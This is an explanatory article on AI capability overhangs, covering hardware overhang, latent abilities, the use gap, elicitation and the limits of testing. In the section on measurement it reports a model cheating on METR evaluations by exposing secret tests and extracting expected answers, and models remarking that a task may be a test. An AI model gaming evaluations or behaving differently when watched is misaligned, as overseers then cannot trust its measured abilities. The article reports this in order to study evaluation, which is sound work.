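# Capability overhang and innovation externalities: how misjudging a new technology shapes its governance

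## What is a capability overhang, and why does it make a technology hard to govern?

A capability overhang is a gap between what an existing technology could do and what people know it can do, or actually do with it. The term comes from writing about artificial intelligence (AI), where it has had several meanings since about 2010. Scientists and officials had earlier misjudged nuclear fission, genetic engineering and encryption when those technologies were new, and governments had to base policy on those judgements. Rules for a new technology rest on early estimates of its abilities, and an overhang means that the estimate is wrong or that practice lags behind it. If the gap closes within months, a rule may prove far too weak or far too strict, or may address a danger that never arrives. The harms and benefits also reach many people who had no part in the decisions.

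Writers on AI use "overhang" for three different gaps. Hardware overhang is computing power that software can't yet fully exploit. Latent ability is what a finished system can do but its makers and testers haven't discovered. The use gap is the difference between what a system is known to be able to do and what most people and organisations use it for.

### Hardware overhang

By October 2010, writers on the future of AI were using "hardware overhang" for the possibility that powerful hardware would arrive well before the software to use it. Computing hardware gets cheaper fairly steadily, but the ideas behind software as capable as a human mind may come late. If they do, computers by then will be much better than one such program needs, and their owners could immediately run many copies of it, or a faster or larger version. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who both worked on the long-term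 risks of AI, made a similar argument in 2012 under the name "computing overhang". By this reasoning, someone who thinks the software will be hard to write should expect powerful AI later, but also a sharper change when it comes.

*Hardware overhang* (2018), a page by the AI forecasting research project AI Impacts, defines a hardware overhang as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time somebody develops the software. If each copy of the new software needs 1% of the hardware that owners could divert to it, they can run a hundred copies on the first day.

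The delay that produces such a ratio need not be long. If the installed stock of hardware doubles every two years, it grows a hundredfold in a little over thirteen years. If the software arrives that long after there was first enough hardware to run one copy, the stock could run about a hundred. That is the maximum, because owners use their machines for other things; if they give up a tenth of them, ten copies run. AI Impacts also describes the opposite case, in which the software comes before the hardware is cheap. The first powerful system is then very expensive to build, and such systems stay rare for a while.

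The discussion site LessWrong has an entry on "computing overhang" that attributes it mainly to new algorithms that use existing machines far more efficiently than the old ones did. The entry cites a 2010 report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which describes a benchmark production-planning model that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for the other 43,000. But the algorithmic gain took fifteen years, about a doubling every year, and a planner who followed the field would have seen it coming. An overhang requires a gain that comes in one step or goes unnoticed.

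The term "hardware overhang" has never had a settled meaning. *Taboo "compute overhang"*, a forum post, reports that its author's friends gave different answers when asked what it meant. The most common was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists, which the post does not consider a useful concept. It suggests instead that there is an overhang to the extent that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs, the computations that produce models. This definition matters in the dispute over pausing AI development. A country could have an overhang in the AI Impacts sense but not in this one if it had plenty of scattered machines on which to run copies but lacked the single large cluster that a bigger training run needs.

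### Latent ability

Jack Clark (2022), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, used the term for finished models in issue 310 of his newsletter, *Import AI*. He was commenting on a list by the researcher Jason Wei of 137 abilities, from arithmetic to Swahili proverbs, that language models (programs trained to predict text) had gained abruptly as developers made them larger. Clark pointed out that researchers knew of these abilities only because somebody had tested for them. Models presumably had other abilities that nobody had thought to test for, and so "today's models are far more capable than we think".

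Four months later OpenAI released its model GPT-4, and Clark (2023) made the same point about that single product in *Import AI 321*. Neither OpenAI nor the companies that deployed GPT-4 with it knew everything it could do, so nobody knew the full range of plausible misuses, which is what concerns a regulator.

Clark was inferring from how the known cases had come to light, and had not measured how many remained hidden. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), which Clark wrote with Dario Amodei and others, had already explained how a developer could know so little about its own product. A model's average error at predicting text, its "loss", falls along a smooth curve as developers add data and computing power. Developers can forecast that curve, so they can know that the next model will be better, but they cannot tell from it which particular tasks the model will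 be able to do.

The term entered policy writing with *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by 24 authors from AI companies, universities and think tanks. It concerns frontier models, those at or near the highest level of general ability at their time. The paper credits Clark with the term and supplies some of the evidence that his argument lacked. Users had found, for instance, that a model solved problems better if they asked it to reason step by step. This was a case of elicitation, which means drawing out an ability that a model already has without altering the model. Outside tools can also extend what a model does, just as a carpenter's toolbox partly determines what she can build. In the paper's example, a model with a calculator and a search engine can do more than the same model alone. Faults can stay hidden too. Years after OpenAI released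 GPT-3, an earlier model, a user discovered a nonsense string that made it malfunction.

### The use gap

In January 2026 OpenAI gave the term a third meaning. *AI for self empowerment* (OpenAI, 2026) defined the capability overhang as the gap between what AI systems can now do and the value that most people, businesses and countries get from them. *Ending the Capability Overhang* (OpenAI, 2026), a report on national adoption, compared what the tools can do with how typical users use them. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who heads the company's programme for governments, presented that report to the public. His *How countries can end the capability overhang* (Osborne, 2026) instead placed the gap between groups of people, those who take advantage of the tools "and everybody else".

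These wordings mean different things. The report compares heavy users with typical ones, and OpenAI concedes in a footnote that this does not accurately measure the limit of what the tools can do. If every subscriber used the product equally little, the measured gap would be zero even though the real gap would be at its widest. OpenAI also sells the remedy, so its framing of the problem calls for some caution, but that is little reason to deny that the gap exists.

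A use gap does not always involve a mistake. OpenAI lists connectivity, affordability, language coverage and the mix of industries among the possible causes of differences between countries. A clinic may understand what the technology could do for it but be unable to afford a subscription.

| Kind of overhang | Who is mistaken, and about what | What closes the gap | What a regulator would see |
|---|---|---|---|
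| Hardware overhang | Forecasters and officials, about how much new software could do with machines already in place | New software or a much more efficient algorithm | Nothing odd while hardware spreads for other purposes, then many copies of a powerful system almost at once |
| Latent ability | Developers and testers, about what a finished system can do | A better prompt, tool or method of further training | A system that passed its tests begins to do things the test report never mentioned, with no new release |
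| Use gap | Users and employers, about what known abilities could do for them (some lack only money, skills or permission) | Training, cheaper access, better products, imitation of early users | Small effects in official statistics, then rapid change in many workplaces |

The gaps can also compound. If a model already runs on thousands of machines and one user finds a prompt that brings out a new ability, every other user can copy it the same day.

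### Costs and gains that fall on other people

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who took no part in the decision that caused it. For example, someone who drives a diesel car through town saves time, but people on the pavement breathe the exhaust.

A spillover is a positive externality of innovation, meaning knowledge or value that others gain without paying the innovator. If one café learns that its customers like to order ahead by phone, for example, the café across the road can copy the idea for free.

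A dual-use technology has both beneficial and harmful uses, and the harmful ones are often military. Ammonium nitrate, for example, is used in both fertilizer and explosives.

An overhang makes all of these harder to account for. A company deciding whether to release a system can weigh only the harms and benefits it knows about, so even a conscientious one will leave out the effects of abilities that nobody has found. Testing alone does not settle whether an ability will do harm or good because, as Anderljung and colleagues observe, the harm may depend almost entirely on a context that developers cannot see. Drafting propaganda, for example, takes the same skill as drafting a company's internal announcements. They add that nearly every attempt to stop bad uses of AI also hinders good ones, so a regulator who suppresses an ability before anyone understands it may give up benefits that no one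 has yet counted.

### The dilemma of control

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, stated the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can still steer it, but they know too little about its harmful social consequences to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). Collingridge called this later condition entrenchment.

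*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on the dilemma, breaks control of a technology down into technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build political support. A government may know exactly what is wrong and still lack the statute or the votes to act on it.

Collingridge was writing about ignorance of a technology's consequences. An overhang adds ignorance of its abilities, and it also affects when people can respond. When a technology spreads slowly, there is usually a middle period in which some harms have begun to show and changing course is still fairly easy. A hardware overhang can eliminate that period, since the hundredth copy may start on the same day as the first. If the overhang is a latent ability, the period may pass before anyone has a reason to change course, because the system has already spread by the time anyone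 discovers the ability.

The release of LLaMA, a language model from Meta, shows how short the period can be. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for access to the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run the model. Within a week, as Anderljung and colleagues recount, users had posted the weights on several websites in breach of Meta's terms. If a tester had found a dangerous ability in the second week, nobody could have recalled the model. Anderljung and colleagues add in a footnote that people may not learn how important it was to contain a model until after others have published, reproduced or stolen it.

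Wide use is one of the main ways people find out what a model can do. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in 2023 that developers discover some of a model's abilities only after deploying it to a million people. Releasing a model widely therefore reveals more about its abilities but also reduces control over it. Staged release, which expands access in steps so that developers can learn from each step before the next, is meant to reveal those abilities while giving up less control.

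The use gap is the exception, and may even help officials. When people know what a system can do but few yet use it that way, officials have something like the middle period that the other kinds of overhang take away. But officials who mistake low use for a sign that the system can do little will let that time pass without acting.

Genus and Stirling complain that later writers constantly cite Collingridge's dilemma but engage very little with the conclusions he drew from it. He thought people inevitably make mistakes, so he looked for decisions that people could correct at low cost rather than for better predictions. That meant keeping several technical options open instead of relying on one, and choosing many small units over a few huge ones with long lead times. He defined the "control cost" of a decision as the cost of applying a remedy if the decision turns out to be mistaken. When nobody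 knows that cost beforehand, he preferred the option with low fixed costs, because less money is lost if it fails. A large part of this approach's appeal is that nobody has to measure an overhang. For AI, it would favour access through a company's servers, which the company can withdraw, over weights that anybody can download and keep.

The same article finds weaknesses in Collingridge's approach. He wanted the people whom a technology affects to have a say, but he did not explain how to identify them in advance or how they could prevail against more powerful interests. The small, reversible steps he favored are also poorly suited to problems such as climate change, which require urgent, large-scale change. Genus and Stirling also report an older criticism from other scholars, that he treats technology and society as separate and so overlooks how much people decide about both while a technology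 is moving from the laboratory to the market.

The doubt about small steps is especially serious when abilities are latent. Trial and error works if the result of each step appears before the next one is taken. Suppose a developer widens access ten times without incident, and a user then finds an ability that the model had from the start. The nine uneventful steps after the first were no evidence that the first had been safe. Incremental release does not guarantee a warning, though it usefully limits how many people have the system when the ability is discovered.

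### Errors of direction and errors of time

Underestimating what a technology can do usually leads to rules that are too weak, or to no rules. Overestimating it leads to needless restrictions or to money spent on something that does not work. Judgements about harm can also err in either direction. Genus and Stirling recall that in the 1930s, the findings of the leading scientific authority on environmental lead established a mistaken threshold for safe exposure.

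Overestimates can be harder to catch than underestimates, which are exposed once somebody publicly demonstrates what the technology can do. Collingridge described a "hedging circle" among energy planners, who assumed generous growth in demand, just in case, and built supply to match. Consumers then used more energy because it was plentiful, which made the forecast look correct. A very strict rule can also keep an overestimate from being discovered, because if nobody may run an experiment, nobody learns that it would have been harmless.

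Errors also differ in whether they concern what existing systems can do or what later systems will do and when. Anderljung and colleagues warn of both when they write that dangerous capabilities can arise "unpredictably and undetected". Clark also moved between the two. Wei's list recorded abilities that larger models had and smaller ones lacked, which makes the next model hard to forecast, and Clark took it as a sign that existing models had abilities nobody had found. That is a fair inference, but the two kinds of error have different remedies. More testing can correct an error about existing systems, while for later systems officials have only forecasts and rules they can revise when the forecasts fail.

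When a model solves a problem whose answer was not in its training data, it shows that it has the ability, but when it fails, it may lack the ability or may only have needed a better prompt. Tests therefore set a lower limit on a model's current ability, and they correct underestimates more dependably than overestimates.

Researchers disagree about whether sudden jumps in ability are real. Some call them a mirage created by scoring, because steady improvement can look like a leap when each answer is marked either right or wrong. Anderljung and colleagues reply that right or wrong is often what matters, as when a driverless car either crashes or does not, and that nobody can say in advance which smoother measure would give the correct forecast. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) distinguishes the abrupt development of an ability from its unexpectedness to a human observer. The unexpectedness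 is the problem for regulators, because they can prepare for a jump they foresee, but a gradual rise that nobody tracked will leave them as unprepared as a sudden one.

The same official can underrate a model already in use while overrating the one due in two years. The resulting law may be strict about systems that do not exist and barely regulate the ones in use.

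## How can a finished system do more than its makers know?

Officials sometimes underrate a model already in use because its developer underrates it too. The engineers at an AI company choose the data and write the procedure that trains a language model, but the model's abilities emerge from the training, and nobody has a list of them.

### Why training leaves abilities unlisted

Training starts with a very large collection of text. The model processes a passage and gives a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. The algorithm repeats this over trillions of tokens and measures only how wrong the predictions are on average.

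Many different skills lower that error. Someone who can follow a chess game will predict the next move in a game record better than someone who knows only which moves are common. Being able to add helps predict the last line of a sum, and keeping track of the clues helps predict the end of a detective story. The algorithm strengthens whatever lowers the error and keeps no record of what it has strengthened, so the developer sees the error fall without seeing which skill lowered it.

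Developers train the predictor further to turn it into a product. They show it examples of good answers and, increasingly since late 2024, use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and an algorithm reinforces the attempts that succeeded. This training makes the model better at the problems it covers. It also sets the model's default performance, which may be well below its best. For example, a model trained on the games of both masters and beginners can imitate either, but an ordinary request may produce play at a level in between.

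The developer then tests the tasks it has thought of, usually with a few wordings of each. But an ability appears only in response to some input, and there are far too many inputs to try. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 different prompts of twenty tokens. Most are gibberish, but even the sensible ones are too many to test, and nobody can yet identify all of a model's abilities by examining its weights.

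### How elicitation works

The easiest form of elicitation is a better prompt. Asking a model to reason step by step helps because the model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token it produces. Answering at once leaves very little computation for the whole problem, while writing out the steps allows more and lets the model use its intermediate results. A few worked examples in the prompt can also help by indicating which of many possible kinds of text the model should continue.

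Tools make up for things the model does badly. The model writes a command, ordinary software carries it out, and the result becomes part of the model's input. Even a calculator helps only if the model calls it at the right moment.

A scaffold is software that runs a model in a loop. It gives the model a goal, carries out each action the model proposes, returns the outcome and prompts it for the next action. It may also store notes, restart failed attempts or divide the work among several copies of the model. Because of the loop, a model doesn't have to write a program correctly on the first try; it can read the error message and fix the fault.

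Fine-tuning is a small amount of further training, often on a few thousand examples. Because it changes the weights, it can be unclear whether it draws out an existing ability or adds a new one. The difference is probably one of degree. If a few hundred examples can produce a skill that would take billions of words to learn from scratch, the model already had most of the skill.

Finally, a user can use more computing time on each answer, by letting the model reason for longer or by having it try many times. The effect of repeated attempts is easy to calculate and surprisingly large.

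### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent try, it fails all k tries with probability (1 − p)^k. It therefore solves the problem at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Chance of success per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

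Testers can miss an ability that a model shows only occasionally. Suppose a model succeeds at a task on 2% of tries, and a tester allows it ten. The tester has an 82% chance of seeing no success and will probably report that the model cannot do the task. But a user who makes a hundred tries has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

Repeated attempts help only if there is a reliable way to recognise a correct answer. A hundred tries at 2% produce about two right answers and 98 wrong ones, and someone who cannot tell them apart is no better off. Even a fairly good check may not be enough. If it wrongly accepts one bad answer in twenty, the first answer it accepts will be right only 29% of the time. Repetition therefore works best in fields such as programming and mathematics, where a computer can run the code or verify the proof.

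Each try must also have a real chance of succeeding. A model that averages 2% on a hundred problems might have a 2% chance on each, or it might always solve two and never solve the rest, in which case repetition adds nothing. Real models fall somewhere between these extremes. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports how Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, did on 19 software tasks that would each take a person more than eight hours. The model solved 14 of them at least some of the time but only four reliably. More tries would help with the ten it solved unreliably, but there is no sign that they would help with the five it never solved.

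### Compute-equivalent gain

By 2023 there were dozens of techniques for improving a finished model, each tested on different tasks. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Tom Davidson and colleagues proposed a common scale for them, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model) to get the same improvement without the technique.

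Suppose a model scores 40% on a test and a new scaffold raises the score to 55%. If reaching 55% without the scaffold would have taken five times as much training compute, the scaffold's compute-equivalent gain on that test is five. In general, if training compute C produces a score S(C) and a technique raises that score to S*, the gain is C′/C, where S(C′) = S*.

Davidson and colleagues used published results, not new experiments, to assess tools, prompting methods, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and ways of generating training data. They expressed each gain as an equivalent increase in training compute. Most of the techniques were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% as much compute as the original training, so a law that classifies models by training compute would miss almost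 all of these gains.

One weakness of the scale is that the gain depends on how steeply the score rises with compute. A technique that adds fifteen points has a gain of ten on a test where a tenfold increase in compute also adds fifteen points, but a gain of a thousand on a test where that increase adds only five. Multiplying the gains of two techniques can also overstate their combined effect, since both may correct the same mistakes. The figures describe models from 2023, and developers have since built step-by-step reasoning into training, so a prompt that asks for it now adds much less.

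### Gains from outside the model

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, update the classification. They use "non-model gains" for improvements in ability that come from neither the initial training nor the standard training that follows it, and they distinguish inference gain, systems gain and asset gain. Nine of the eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, which trains frontier models, so the paper is partly a developer's admission that it cannot anticipate everything its customers will do.

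Inference gain comes from using more computing power when the model answers. This did little for early language models, but became important once reinforcement learning produced models that could use long chains of reasoning. The extra computing can help a smaller model match a larger one. Qwen3-4B, a Chinese model with only four billion weights, performed about as well as OpenAI's larger o3-mini when researchers had it repeatedly merge its own candidate answers. Another Chinese model, DeepSeek-V3.2, beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several well-known benchmarks by producing 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Anyone can download models like Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-V3.2, so no company can cut off a user who finds a better way to run them.

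Systems gain comes from what people build around the model, including tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning for a narrow purpose. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and became the first agent of its kind to find a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the people who could fix it. Outside groups have since built their own systems to find flaws. In the autumn of 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built an elaborate scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for a spying campaign. A scaffold can be expensive to develop, but others can copy it for free once somebody publishes the design.

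Asset gain comes from things the developer does not have, such as a government's list of undisclosed software flaws, unpublished data on pathogens, or military hardware. The developer cannot test for it, and few people outside the owning institution could estimate it. To show how large it might be, Goemans and colleagues cite a result from Davidson's survey in which specialised data had the same effect as a thousandfold increase in training compute. That result comes from particular tasks, and a moderate improvement can look very large when expressed as equivalent compute. There is better evidence that only a few actors hold such assets.

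These gains often combine. An agent that looks for security flaws, for example, needs a scaffold to examine the code and a great deal of computing time to try out attacks. Inference gains are the easiest to forecast, because researchers have begun to find regular relationships between computing time and performance. Systems gains are harder to forecast because they depend more on invention, and gains from assets are hard to measure even today.

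As a result, developers increasingly ask what someone with a given budget could get out of a model in a given time, instead of looking for the model's absolute limit. This question is more manageable, but its answer goes out of date when computing gets cheaper or a better scaffold appears, even if the model stays the same. Future models that keep learning after release would make this problem worse, because their weights would differ from the ones the developer tested.

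### One model, two scores

The puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 shows how much the setup can matter. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, released it in March 2026. Its small interactive games have no stated rules or goal, so a player has to explore, remember what happened and make a plan.

OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol at first did badly on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. This puzzled the company, because the model had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the remedy. One setting kept the model's earlier reasoning available as the game went on. The other, compaction, condensed the history of a long session so that it still fitted into the model's input. With both settings enabled, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model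 on the public leaderboard had got past the first.

The gap persisted in OpenAI's next models. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% with the foundation's standard scaffold, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The model scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own scaffold, according to Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026). It ran at its maximum reasoning effort, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026), so a lack of thinking time does not explain the lower score.

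In November 2026 its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100%, but only with a special setup (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). On the standard setup, the same model scored about 30 points lower.

Each score measures a model and a scaffold together, so Constantin's headline seems only half right in crediting the scaffold. The weights were the same in both runs, but a scaffold that stores notes cannot solve a puzzle by itself. Comparing models from different companies requires a common scaffold, so the score on the standard setup is the right figure for that purpose. A regulator who wants to know what users could achieve with the model needs the highest score anyone has obtained, which is 100%.

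The setup does not always matter this much. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, replaced its testing software in January 2026 and ran several models on both versions. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that two of five models, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better with the old software on the original tasks. On a newer set of tasks, the three models that METR ran on both versions got almost the same overall results from each. An outsider cannot know in advance whether changing the setup will add nothing or thirty points.

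### Why measurement is getting harder

METR's main measure is the time horizon. Testers give a model many tasks, mostly in software, and record how long each takes a human expert. They then fit a curve showing how the model's success rate changes with task length. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50%, so a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take an expert two hours.

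METR updated the measure on November 20, 2026, adding much longer tasks and open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

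Doubling every 3.6 months means growing about tenfold in a year. At that rate, a test whose hardest tasks take a week would need ten-week tasks a year later, and timing them properly would mean paying experts to spend ten weeks on each. METR was already short of such timings in January. Of the 31 tasks in its set that took eight hours or more, it had measured human times for only five and estimated the rest.

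When a model solves nearly every task in the set, too few hard ones remain to locate the 50% point. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about twelve hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Cotra, who works there. Her colleague David Rein, quoted in the newsletter Understanding AI, called the measurement "extremely noisy".

An outside analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), allowed for errors in the human completion times. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but no version of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. The rate of progress is thus better established than the level of any one model. A second outside analysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), re-analysed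 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people between two and thirty minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from three minutes to thirty is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

A different difficulty is that no program can mark open-ended work. In one of METR's new tasks, models designed tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on an article in MIT Technology Review. Yet the ratings had risen within a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Expert judgement is slow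 and expensive, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

Models also cheat on evaluations. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same scaffold. On one task, the model used code hidden in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests, and on another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts.

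Outside testers also have little time with a model before its release, whereas the public has it for months afterward. For its pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had access for ten business days and used five tasks.

### Why a test gives only a lower bound

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model the problem mathematically. They assume that dangerous abilities fall along a single scale of severity, y. A model's true level is y_t, and the testers' estimate, ŷ, is the highest level at which any test detects the ability. Tests above the true level always fail, so the estimate can easily be too low but cannot be too high.

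How low depends on the sensitivity of the tests, r(y), which is the rate at which they detect ability around level y. The estimate is ŷ or less only if every test between ŷ and the true level misses. The probability of that is

F(ŷ) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), where the integral runs from ŷ up to y_t.

Suppose the sensitivity is 2 per unit at every level. The estimate then falls short by half a unit on average, and by more than a whole unit about one time in seven. Officials testing whether a model has passed some danger threshold have a 63% chance of detecting it when the model is half a unit past the threshold and an 86% chance when it is one unit past. The chance is zero at the threshold, so even good tests detect the crossing late.

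The error is much larger where there are no tests. If nobody has written a test above level 5, sensitivity there is zero, and the estimate stays at 5 or below even when the model reaches 8. Each further unit of progress then adds a full unit to the error. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing effort between tests near the estimated level of current models and tests for much more severe abilities. They also show how competition between companies and uncertainty about the pace of progress can leave tests for the more severe abilities unwritten.

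The model is a simplification. Skill at hacking and skill at biology do not fall on one scale, and nobody knows r(y) with much accuracy. More seriously, it assumes that an AI model never passes a test for an ability it lacks, and GPT-5.6 Sol came close to doing so when it extracted the expected answers. A test result is a lower bound on ability only after somebody has checked that the AI model solved the task honestly. The written reasoning of some recent AI models also includes remarks that a task may be a test. If these models then behave differently, the result is a poorer guide to ordinary use.

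A lower bound also applies only to the kind of task tested. A model that solves a well-specified programming problem can solve problems of that sort, but the result does not show that it can do a programmer's job. People who assume it does may overestimate the model even though the test was sound.

### Narrow gains and failures in real work

Goemans and colleagues accept that most systems people build on frontier models do not meaningfully advance what AI can do. They also report an objection to their whole argument, which is that the underlying model still limits what a scaffold or more computing time can achieve. Big Sleep and other well-known demonstrations used models at or near the frontier. They reply that more people can reach dangerous results as ordinary models improve, even if the best models still set the upper limit. That is reasonable, but it makes hidden ability less mysterious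 than it may sound, since better prompting does not turn a weak model into a strong one.

Results from real workplaces are also less impressive than benchmark scores. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), written by an international group of scientists, had already warned that research benchmarks fail to capture the complexities of the real world. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how the company's own researchers use AI agents. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), the agents could complete without help 46% of research tasks of two to four hours and succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but they failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of finished models. The research organisation Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, including the two that led its index of general capability.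 *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to quantify the discrepancy by comparing the length of task at which models succeed 80% of the time. Estimates based on benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal data indicated, and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are uncertain because he inferred the benchmark figures from a general index of ability. Some of the internal tasks may also have been impossible, as he discusses. Still, OpenAI found a gap in the same direction, and only a very large error in the index could remove a factor of thirty.

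A model that fails at a job may still be able to do it, because performance at work, like any test result, is only a lower bound on ability. The model may have failed because it lacked information an employee has, such as what a manager really wants or where the company keeps its files. Better scaffolds will probably supply some of this information. They will help less with work that depends on judgement, because repeated attempts are of little use when nobody can quickly tell a good attempt from a bad one. Large hidden abilities are therefore most likely in tasks where a computer can check the result, such as finding flaws in software.

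## How large is the gap between what AI can do and what people do with it?

People leave many well-known abilities of AI systems unused. OpenAI tried to measure this gap in its January 2026 report on national adoption, *Ending the Capability Overhang*, by comparing heavy users of its products with typical ones.

### Seven times the tokens

OpenAI counted reasoning tokens, the text a model produces while it works out an answer. Harder questions usually take more of them, so the company treated the count as a sign of how deeply someone uses the product. It compared only people on ChatGPT Plus, a $20-a-month plan, because they all have the same access to reasoning models. It defined a "power user" as a subscriber at the 95th percentile of reasoning-token use and a "typical user" as one at the median.

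| Comparison | Ratio of reasoning tokens |
|---|---|
| Power user to typical user, in total | 7 |
| Power user to typical user, per message | almost 3 |
| Average OpenAI employee to typical user, in total | 15 |
| Average OpenAI employee to typical user, per message | more than 5 |
| Leading countries to lagging countries, per user | 3 |

Part of the sevenfold gap arises because power users send messages more often. If they consume seven times as many tokens but only three times as many per message, they must send more than twice as many messages. The employee figures compare a mean with a median, and a few extremely heavy users can raise a mean well above what most employees do. But the figures also leave out Codex, the programming tool that many of the company's engineers use most, so they may understate employees' use.

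OpenAI also looked at people using its Enterprise plan, which their employers pay for. Among those active in a given month, 19% had never used data analysis, 14% had never used reasoning and 12% had never used search. These figures are easier to interpret than token counts, though some of the 19% may have jobs with no data to analyse.

Comparing users with each other doesn't show the most the system can do, and almost any product has some customers who use it several times as much as the median customer. Token counts also don't measure value. Someone who asks a muddled question five times may use more tokens than someone who gets a good answer at once, and a more efficient model needs fewer tokens for the same result.

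The country ranking may also partly reflect who can justify paying for a subscription. Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest average use of reasoning, ahead of many richer countries. A subscription costs $20 a month, which is a larger share of income in poorer countries, so subscribers there may be unusually intensive users, as OpenAI acknowledges.

A better measure would sample the tasks in people's jobs, test how many a model can do well, and compare that with how many of those tasks people actually give it. OpenAI's GDPval test covers a version of the first two steps. It contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and by January 2026 OpenAI's models could do about 70% of them as well as an expert in the industry. But OpenAI had no matching record of how often people in those occupations gave such tasks to a model.

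OpenAI's executives described the figure less carefully as they repeated it. Sarah Friar, the company's finance chief, wrote that frontier users "use seven times the amount of intelligence" of the average user (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar*), but nothing in the data shows that tokens are equivalent to intelligence. OpenAI also earns more if customers conclude that they use too little of its product.

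### What an experienced user gets

In *The Overhang* (2026), Ethan Mollick, who studies innovation at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, tries to find out how much one person can do with AI tools. He asked GPT-6 Astra to turn *Zork*, a text-only adventure game from 1977, into a three-dimensional action game. The original describes each place in a paragraph of prose, so the model had to create all the visuals. He also had Anthropic's Fable 5.1 reconstruct the novelist Umberto Eco's library from videos, photographs and two catalogues. Fable placed about 5,000 identifiable books among 27,000 shelf slots and marked each book as certain, a guess or unknown. Mollick estimates that each project would have taken people weeks.

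Mollick also asked GPT-6 Astra for a trailer for his new book. In 45 minutes, the model built an animated scene in Blender, a complicated 3D program, and added a script, voices and music. Mollick is one of the most experienced users of these systems, but he had not known that the model could operate Blender and found out by accident.

Mollick chose and judged these entertaining projects himself, and he says they have plenty of flaws. They are good evidence of what the models can do but weak evidence of how much an ordinary office would gain. His explanation of the gap is more useful. He knew enough about *Zork*, Eco and his own book to notice mistakes and ask for another version. Models also tend not to suggest methods that the user doesn't know to ask for. An untrained person who wants a web page will probably accept the model's default layout because they cannot name an alternative. If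 Mollick is right, teaching people to write prompts will close only part of the gap, because the rest depends on knowledge of the work itself.

Two years earlier, he had described a more basic obstacle in a passage that appears in Carrigan's *The GAI literacy divide increasingly opening up* (2024). Beginners write poor prompts, get poor results and conclude that the model is no good, so they never put in the time to learn. Most had also tried only the free versions, which were much weaker than the paid ones.

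### Evidence from workplaces

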